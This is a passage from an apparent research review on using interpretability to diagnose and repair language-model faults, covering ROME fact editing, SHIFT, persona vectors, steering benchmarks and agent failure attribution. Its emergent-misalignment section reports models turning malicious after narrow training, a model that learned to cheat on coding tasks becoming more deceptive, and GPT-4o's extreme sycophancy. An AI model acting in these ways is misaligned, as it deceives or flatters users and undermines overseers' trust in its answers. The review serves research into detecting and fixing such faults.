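| Rewording | A type of failure and a list of layers | Patching some layers restores the answer, mainly in Llama-3 | 5 to 12% |

The bracket diagnosis comes closest to meeting both standards. It is a general statement that a person can reason with, since it implies that the model already has the right answer available and needs to give it more weight. Its main gap is that it identifies which heads to trust without describing symbolically how they count brackets.

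Zhao and colleagues' classifier meets neither standard by itself. It outputs a probability based on dozens of correlated statistics, and they acknowledge that it "does not reason symbolically" about whether the right features are active. Their two case studies meet both standards much better, but a person had to interpret the features and choose each edit.

The rewording diagnosis is mostly causal. "Localised" means that one kind of intervention succeeds. This gives an engineer a place to start, but it doesn't explain what the model does differently with "5 dollars" than with "$5", or let anyone predict which other rewordings will cause errors.

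### Whether newer models make these errors

Syntax errors have become much rarer. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), they affected 27% of GPT-4's attempts to annotate programs and 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. *CodeEval* (2026) reports average rates across code-trained models of 1.8% for syntax errors and 12.4% for runtime or logic errors. *SciCodePile* (2026) reports that even CodeLlama-7B, one of the models with the bracket problem, fails on scientific code mostly because its programs don't pass their tests.

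Such errors still occur in model-written code. Nogueira and Vieira (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 faulty programs from seven models and found that even the largest models often made simple mistakes. Because they selected programs that had failed, the study doesn't show how common failure is. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) lists missing curly braces among the errors that stopped model-written changes to open-source projects from compiling. In Cangjie, a programming language with little training data, *CangjieBench* (2026) found that GPT-5 failed mainly by using the syntax of other languages.

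Nesting is still difficult when the opening and closing marks look the same. Markdown, a simple format for structured text, uses three backticks both to open and to close a block of code. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on documents with such blocks. In 38% of complete outputs, the content passed its checks but the block boundaries were broken. This rate doesn't represent everyday use, because many of the prompts called for awkward nesting. The models had no comparable trouble with JSON, a data format whose opening and closing brackets differ.

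The evidence on reasoning errors comes only from small models. Zhao and colleagues tested one model with 8 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues say they don't know how their findings change with scale. Neither study suggests that a current frontier model would fail on sums with single-digit numbers.

Bracket errors can also reappear in a model that had stopped making them. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) reran an evaluation of two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B that had been further trained on code. The share of answers that were invalid Python rose from 0.42% for each version in the first run to 63% and 67% in the second, while the original model stayed at 0.4%. Nearly all of the worse version's invalid answers had an extra or mismatched closing bracket. A larger language model that graded the code approved 61% of that version's invalid answers, whereas Python's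 syntax check rejects all of them without any knowledge of the model's internals. Fetanat could not determine the cause, which might be a fault in how the trained versions were stored or loaded, and did not test whether unreliable components were outweighing reliable ones.

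## How have wrong facts, misleading cues and unwanted traits been diagnosed and repaired?

The bracket repair amplified the same attention heads at every token. Correcting a single wrong fact, such as a model's claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, requires a much narrower change. The model should give the new answer however the user words the question, and its answers about other landmarks should stay the same.

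### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls a fact and then edited the weights there. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then again with random noise added to the representation of "Space Needle". They then restored activations one at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". This procedure, called causal tracing, is an early form of activation patching.

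Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers receive a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

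Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that turns a key representing the subject into a value representing facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers record the subject's key, $k_*$, averaged over several contexts. They then search for a value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". The edit is

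$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For another subject with key $k$, the output changes by $v_* - Wk_*$ times

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

If this ratio is 0, the edit doesn't affect the other subject at that layer, and if it is 0.1, the other subject receives a tenth of the change. Unintended changes should therefore mostly affect subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's key.

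Meng and colleagues tested the method by inserting false facts, because a model that had already learned a true fact could pass the test even if the insertion failed. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL in per cent.

| Editing method | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
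| Retraining one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Retraining with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| Editing "knowledge neurons" | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. Editing knowledge neurons also relies on a diagnosis, since it selects neurons by their estimated influence on the fact, but it hardly changed the answers.

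The edits had side effects that these scores don't measure. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also generated the false claim that he had invented the first vaccine. Edits work in only one direction, so a developer who changes the location the model gives for the Space Needle must make a second edit to change which landmark it associates with Seattle. Volunteers found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than text from a model retrained with limited weight changes. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them.

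### Where tracing locates a fact and where editing works

Meng and colleagues took the success of edits in the middle layers as confirmation that models store facts there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited each at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability $p$ it achieved:

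$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. Edits at layer 6 did not work better on facts that tracing placed around layer 6. The correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet those methods could still change them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

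ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This lack of variation is unlikely to account for the whole result, because Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects. They also found it with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of adding noise.

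They also tested whether tracing might be more useful for erasing or strengthening a fact, since knowing where the fact is should help with both. They tried two further variants and three other editing methods as well. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. It helped most clearly in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite a noisy subject.

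These results undermine using tracing to choose a layer for each edit, and citing a successful edit as proof that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. Restoring the traced activations does bring back the right answer, so the results don't show that the tracing results are wrong. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing identifies where information is during a run, whereas editing depends on where a change can override it. They hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers.

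Tracing was also useful on average, because it identified the last token of the subject's name as important, and ROME works better at that token than at others. Its results for layers are less certain, since Zhang and Nanda found that the peak around layer 16 depends largely on the use of noise. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so tracing might be a better guide for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

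Researchers still commonly present diagnosis as the first step towards repair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organise *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, around locating the responsible components and then manipulating them. But some people who use ROME skip the diagnosis. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing models' moral judgements, applied ROME at a software library's default layer and did no tracing. Given Hase and colleagues' results, skipping the tracing probably did little harm. The study used GPT-2 XL, with a smaller experiment on Llama-2-7B, so it provides no evidence about current models.

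Newer models don't necessarily tolerate such edits well. Han and colleagues' edits to Qwen2.5-7B failed, although they were trying to repair errors in reasoning, which is harder than replacing a fact. Edits also leave traces in the weights. ROME adds multiples of a single vector to the rows of one matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this pattern can help identify the edited layer. An auditor could use such a method to look for tampering.

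### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

A classifier may rely on a misleading cue and still answer correctly on all its training data. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses in short professional biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They made the case extreme by training only on male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender alone.

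Their repair, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still removed.

Removing every feature in turn would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. If $m$ is the classifier's loss and $f$ a feature's activation, the simplest estimate of the effect of removing the feature is

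$$\widehat{IE} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\,(0 - f)$$

The researchers used a more accurate version that measures the gradient at ten values between $f$ and 0, which produced a circuit of 67 features. They read the texts that activated each feature and checked which words became more or less likely when it was removed. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.

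They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The second column shows how often its answer matched the person's gender, treating "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50%.

| Method | Profession right (%) | Matches gender (%) | Worst of the four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
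| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing, the main competing method, limits the classifier to measures of how closely a text matches a list of named concepts.

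The first two columns also show how the repair affected people who fitted the gender stereotype and people who did not. Let $P$ be the share of professions right and $G$ the share of answers that match gender. Accuracy is then $P + G - 0.5$ on male professors and female nurses, and $P - G + 0.5$ on female professors and male nurses. The original classifier was right about 99% of the first group and 25% of the second. SHIFT changed these figures to 93% and 85%, and retraining raised them to 95% and 91%. Removing the features reduced accuracy somewhat for the first group because gender had been a perfect guide to their professions.

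The labels were needed because the training data give no way to distinguish the cue from the task. A feature for nursing and a feature for women both help the classifier get those biographies right, so choosing which one to remove requires knowing what each represents, not just measuring its effect. The researchers planned to repeat the procedure with neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

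Balanced data can replace labels. The researchers used it to find the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender, and removing those gave the same overall accuracy as SHIFT. The labels are therefore most valuable when no balanced data exists, as might happen if a company had never employed a male nurse. The neurons were hard to read, and they also seem to have mixed gender with useful information, because removing them helped much less than removing features even when the researchers selected them with balanced data.

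Someone also has to judge what is irrelevant to the task, as with the career breaks in the loan example. Marks and colleagues' case was simpler because they already knew that gender was the misleading cue. They argue that SHIFT can also remove cues nobody has identified in advance, but this experiment is weak evidence for that, because people are more likely to recognise a cue when they know what to look for. SHIFT also can't remove anything the SAEs fail to capture, which in this model was 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

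SHIFT has since worked on other models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with a new method, CircuitLasso, on the same task in three language models. CircuitLasso matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy on professions, kept the match with gender near 50%, and needed fewer features and much less computing time.

### Predicting errors on new kinds of input

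Explanations can also help a developer decide which answers to distrust. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model is more likely to be right about an unfamiliar input if it uses the same variables it uses to answer familiar ones correctly. They tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using symbolic models from earlier research and distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate the variables.

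Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable's activations from the new input into inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. In the sentence about John and Mary, for example, the right answer is "Mary", the second name. If the model worked out the position as usual, its position variable should hold "second". Copying that variable into a sentence about Anna and Tom should then make the model answer "Tom", even if the right answer was originally "Anna". The score for a new input is the share of cases in which the model gives the expected answer after copying. This is interchange intervention accuracy calculated for one source at a time. The predictions come from the model's own answer to the new input, so the method doesn't require the right answer.

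Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained on right and wrong answers. They also tried value probing, which checks how clearly a classifier can read the variable's value. They changed the inputs in ways that should not affect the answer, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs in the price task that Wu and colleagues used to study Alpaca. The table gives AUROC in per cent, first on ordinary inputs, then on changed ones. UnlearnHP is a test of instruction following.

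| Method | Prices, new currency | Multiple choice, distracting text | UnlearnHP, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens | 79.3 → 63.1 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 68.2 → 73.9 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 95.5 → 62.7 | 80.4 → 69.4 | 94.0 → 64.8 |
| Probe on the causal variables | 95.5 → 69.3 | 80.4 → 69.4 | 94.0 → 65.0 |
| Value probing | 88.8 → 77.7 | 79.8 → 77.4 | 77.4 → 64.9 |
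| Counterfactual simulation | 90.7 → 85.6 | 78.5 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 77.2 |

Probes matched or beat counterfactual simulation on these tasks until the inputs changed. Across ten kinds of change, counterfactual simulation did best on eight and beat earlier methods by 13.84% on average. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the use of causal features. But in these three tasks, a probe on the causal variables lost almost as much accuracy as a probe on the last token, so most of the advantage seems to come from intervening on the variables rather than just knowing where they are.

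The method can miss an important kind of error, in which the model clearly represents the wrong position and answers accordingly, because the swaps will still succeed and the score will be high. Huang and colleagues also found that some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

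Someone also has to know the symbolic model in advance. For multiple-choice questions in subjects as different as algebra and law, Huang and colleagues' symbolic model covered only the format. On ordinary inputs, the method did slightly worse than the language model's own confidence. DAS may miss variables that the language model stores non-linearly, and each prediction requires many extra runs of the language model. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a larger share of the warnings would be false if errors were rare, as with Zhao and colleagues' classifier.

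### Persona vectors

A trait such as flattery or malice can affect answers on any subject, so developers look for something that they can measure and change across all of them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors for this purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that the method starts with a description of the trait in ordinary language. It then takes the difference between the average activations when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't:

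$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait, so steering towards flattery can produce anything from mild agreeableness to absurd praise. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait, even after retraining has accidentally strengthened it. Developers can also monitor how far a model's activations lie along the vector without changing the activations.

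*Steering at the Source* (2026), which proposes controlling personas through particular attention heads, shows how researchers use opposing instructions to produce the contrast. For "evil", one instruction is to take satisfaction in human suffering, and the other is to be kind and helpful. The study uses similar pairs for flattery and hallucination.

A persona vector has a readable name from the start, and steering tests whether it affects the behaviour that the name describes. But the contrasting instructions used to derive it may differ in more than the intended trait. An "evil" assistant might also be more theatrical, and the vector would include both differences. Steering can also damage unrelated abilities, as earlier work with SAE features showed, so a lower trait score isn't enough for a successful repair.

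### The features behind emergent misalignment

Researchers can make a persona vector only for a trait they have already named, but in emergent misalignment they had to find out what had changed in the model. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

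The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, searched for the cause as follows:

1. Run GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after the harmful training, and compare the average activation of each of 2.1 million SAE features.
2. Select 1,000 features whose activation increased most.
3. Steer GPT-4o with each of them, and keep the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
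4. Read the texts that activate those ten, and label them.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Weakening it in the retrained models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

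The labels suggest why narrow training has such broad effects. A villain might produce both insecure code and advice to rob a bank, though the first doesn't imply the second. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that the harmful training strengthened those most likely to give bad code or advice. They found separate evidence in o3-mini, a reasoning model that sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its chain of thought after they rewarded it for wrong answers.

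The ten features have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in those trained on subtly wrong advice, and the models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers. Wang and colleagues call this comparison suggestive because they trained only one model on each dataset. They also say that circuits may be needed to explain how the features interact.

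The toxic persona feature also works as a warning sign of misalignment. Its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set of experiments. It rose when only 5% of the training examples were harmful, although the standard test found no misalignment. Misalignment appeared on that test when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were harmful. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model showed 0% misalignment on the same test but had become more deceptive on others.

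Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily, and compared models before and after a short period of training. When they used activations on the training data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activation increased most. A person could have noticed them there, but it is less clear how to test a feature's effect on a problem that nobody has observed yet.

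The 10% limit on incoherent answers guards against only one side effect of steering. A steered model could lose some of its ability at maths or coding and still write fluently, so a coherence check would not reveal the loss.

Retraining without using the features also repaired the model. Thirty-five training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, reduced the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely than the one retrained on secure code to write insecure code, the fault that the harmful training had taught directly.

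## Do repairs guided by an explanation beat repairs made without one?

Wang and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to a few features, but brief retraining on secure code removed nearly all of it without using knowledge of those features. An explanation can be right, and can even lead to a working repair, without being necessary. A developer has to compare repairs made with and without the explanation to find out whether it was needed.

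Each alternative tests something different. Prompting takes the least effort, and if a prompt works as well, the developer didn't need access to the model's internals. Fine-tuning, or collecting better data, tests whether the model could have learned the right behaviour from examples without a diagnosis. In Marks and colleagues' experiment on gender, for example, training the classifier on balanced data worked about as well as SHIFT with retraining. An edit of equal size in an arbitrary place tests whether the explanation helped locate the repair. If one of these alternatives works better, the explanation may still be true, but it wasn't worth the effort for that repair.

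### Prompting against steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and interpretability methods on the same tasks in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. In the detection task, a method has to recognise whether a text contains a concept. In the steering task, it has to make the model include the concept in its reply to an unrelated instruction, for instance by mentioning baseball in a recipe.

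A language model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean,

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

and it is 0 if any of the ratings is 0. A fluent reply that includes the concept but only partly follows the instruction scores 1.5, while one that rambles about baseball and ignores the recipe scores 0. The table gives averages over both models.

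| Method | How it steers | Mean score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
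| SAE feature | Amplifies the feature with the concept's label | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the probe's direction | 0.098 |

Prompting leads overall because of its result on the larger model, where it scored 1.07 and LoReFT scored 0.77. On the smaller model, both scored 0.71. SAE features, the most readable of the internal methods, scored near the bottom.

SAE features also did worse at detection, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.94 for the difference in means. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, the AUROC rose to 0.92, but the steering score stayed at about 0.16. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the same gap between what activates a feature and what the feature does.

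AxBench is an imperfect test of repairs. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that concepts taken from SAE features are often very fine-grained, and that the benchmark samples its instructions instead of designing them to test each concept. A more important problem for our question is that instruction-tuned models learn to include a topic on request. A model that miscalculates has usually been given a clear instruction already, so a better prompt may help it less.

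### Whether newer methods change the ranking

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) blame the SAE features' poor scores partly on their labels. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to user tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. With these labels, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sites.

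The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all of them, and popular tags are simpler than many of AxBench's concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels and stayed ahead of steering. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production, and they think it is mainly useful for testing whether labels are right.

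Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to learn from prompting. They ran a model on the same reply with and without a steering instruction in the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their replacement decides at each token how hard to push:

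$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and the learned values $w$ and $b$ determine the push based on the current activation. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the best versions compare favourably with prompting on AxBench and on persona traits. The explanation improved the method in this case, because they found out what prompts do inside the model and then imitated it.

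The advantage over prompting shrinks when side effects are counted. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including this one, on the two Gemma models. They measured the strength of the concept as well as fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. On Gemma-2-9B, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that edits every layer raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, but caused an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. The result depends on how Yang and colleagues weigh the side effects, and someone who cares only about mathematics might rank the methods differently.

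*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to practical use by testing agents that must decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. With Qwen3-8B, one steering method made slightly more correct decisions than prompting (42.0% against 40.5%) but succeeded less often in the follow-up (16.25% against 24.5%). Across three models, prompting beat every steering method on following instructions and on follow-up success. As of October 2026, prompting still leads when evaluations include side effects or later steps, at least in models of this size.

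In all these benchmarks, the "explanation" is only a named direction. They don't test repairs based on a fuller diagnosis, such as amplifying the few attention heads that count brackets reliably. But that repair, too, has a simple alternative, an ordinary syntax check.

### The sceptical case

Potts, an interpretability researcher who co-wrote AxBench, thinks the field's contribution to AI safety is its weakest point. His example is the "extreme sycophancy" of GPT-4o, a serious tendency to flatter users that emerged in a deployed model. People detected it from the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the system prompt and the later stages of training. As far as the public knew in August 2025, nobody had used circuits or sets of activations to detect, diagnose or fix it.

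This is a strong example because conditions favoured interpretability. The problem mattered commercially, and OpenAI had the weights, the training data and its own interpretability researchers, which outsiders usually lack. If internal explanations were already the best way to repair a model, OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to use them here.

But sycophancy is easy to see in a model's answers, so behavioural tests were likely to do well here. The company may also have done internal work that it didn't publish. Potts also defines interpretability inconsistently. He counts informal studies of attention as interpretability when he argues that it has improved models, but treats the informal analysis of sycophancy as an alternative to it. This inconsistency doesn't affect his narrower claim that nobody publicly used a mechanistic analysis.

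Potts says that if his livelihood depended on a risk assessment, he would rely on extensive adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to fail eventually as the scenarios become more adversarial.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what Neel Nanda and his colleagues call "pragmatic" interpretability. They choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks and try simple methods first, turning to a circuit only if a probe or a prompt doesn't solve the problem. This helps them avoid producing explanations that nobody needs. The risk is that behavioural tests tend to work already on concrete tasks with quick feedback, whereas Potts's long-term argument concerns cases where those tests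 stop working.

### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, but not the conclusion that the field lacks practical value. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. They define an action as a decision people would not have made without the insight.

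They grade work on two scales. Concreteness is how exactly it specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well experiments support the action's usefulness. Their criteria for success are demanding:

- The method beats standard baselines, including prompting and fine-tuning.
- It works across different settings and random seeds.
- It has a targeted effect and leaves other abilities intact.
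- Its explanations are useful to the people they are for.

Few papers would pass this test. Orgad and colleagues describe their success stories as a small fraction of the literature. They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who called them insufficiently actionable.

Their examples show that the benefit can take several forms. Influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model, helped researchers identify harmful demonstrations in robot learning and achieve state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Another team extracted new chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players. Representation fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoReFT, also grew out of interpretability findings. LoReFT was the best method after prompting on AxBench, so interpretability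 contributed to that result even though the edits LoReFT learns have no readable meaning.

The requirement that people would not otherwise have taken the action is the most important part of the definition and the hardest to verify. Orgad and colleagues list ROME among the well-validated examples. ROME does edit facts, but Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact barely helped in choosing which layer to edit. An experiment can therefore show that an action works without showing that the diagnosis that came before it was correct.

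### When the cause is not the best place to intervene

The mismatch between tracing and editing occurs in systems whose steps anyone can read, as well as with facts stored in weights. An agent built from several calls to a language model passes text from one step to the next, so researchers don't have to label neurons before they intervene. But reading alone isn't enough to find the faulty step. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the best models identified that step from the logs only 14.2% of the time.

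*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) studies a customer-service agent with four modules. A rewriter clarifies the request, a planner breaks it into parts, a router picks a tool, and a generator writes the reply. In a typical routing error, the router picks the tool for changing the items in an order when the customer wants to change the address.

A judge model gives each module's output a severity $\mathrm{sev}_i$ between 0 and 1, and the failure index adds these up:

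$$F = -\sum_i \log(1-\mathrm{sev}_i)$$

Yoon and Kim measured each module's blame by replacing its output with a better one from Claude Sonnet 4.6, rerunning everything after it, and recording how much $F$ fell. Over 500 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the router had the most blame (1.018), followed by the planner (0.817), the generator (0.589) and the rewriter (0.357).

They then tried to repair one module at a time by adding five examples of mistakes and their corrections to its prompt, and tested the agent on 111 other tasks. In the last two columns, a positive number means the agent got worse.

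| Agent's model | Blame on the router | Change in F after correcting the router | Change in F after correcting the rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.018 | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.148 | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.564 | −0.013 | −0.402 |

Correcting the most-blamed module did harm in two of the three models, and correcting the least-blamed one looked better in all three. The differences were modest for GPT-4o-mini, whose average $F$ was about 3.7 before repair. The benefit of correcting the rewriter was not statistically significant in any model after adjustment for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the two repairs was significant for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen.

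When Yoon and Kim inserted the correct action in place of the router's choice, $F$ fell by 2.007 for GPT-4o-mini, so the diagnosis itself was not wrong. But the blame score measures what a perfect router would achieve, and adding five examples to the prompt did not make the router perfect. Rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a stronger model made almost no difference either.

Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules have adapted to the router's usual errors, so correcting those errors disrupts how the modules work together. But the modules are calls to a fixed model, so it is unclear when they would have adapted. A simpler possibility is that the five examples, chosen because they were the most severe errors, made the router favour the wrong tools in ordinary cases. The examples used for Qwen, which was harmed the most, came from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes rather than its own. Testing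 five randomly chosen examples would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Editing one step and rerunning the rest

CausalFlow avoids the mismatch by building the repair into its definition of a cause. Given an agent's failed attempt, it takes each step in turn, has a language model propose three small corrections, and works out what would follow from each. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success:

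$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \leq 3}\ \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the attempt succeeds with } s_i^{(k)} \text{ in place of } s_i\right]$$

The method chooses the successful correction that changes the fewest words. Bonagiri and colleagues report that it repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). They compared it with two methods that let a model criticise and revise its work without locating a step responsible for the failure. The table shows the share of failures each method repaired.

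| Task | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| Python programs (MBPP) | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| Hard web questions (SealQA Hard) | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Medical browsing (MedBrowseComp) | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

On programming, where the researchers could check every repair by running the code, both simpler methods did better. The CausalFlow figures for that task contain an error, since the 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011 problems, not the stated 947.

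The maths result is less impressive than it looks, because the repairs only restored the accuracy the model had when it answered directly. CausalFlow needs the agent to write its work in a structured format, which lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs brought it back to 88.1%. The format itself may have caused many of the 330 failures that CausalFlow had to work on.

On the browsing tasks, the prompt for proposing corrections included the right answer, which a deployed agent wouldn't have, and an instruction not to use it directly. Leaving the answer out lowered the repair rate by 6 percentage points on medical browsing and by 21 on the hard web questions. If the figures are comparable, the 21-point drop is nearly all of the reported 21.9%. Bonagiri and colleagues also had a language model predict whether edited attempts at these tasks would succeed, instead of running the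 agent on them. After checking 30 repairs by hand for each benchmark, they reduced their estimates to 38.4% and 19.9%.

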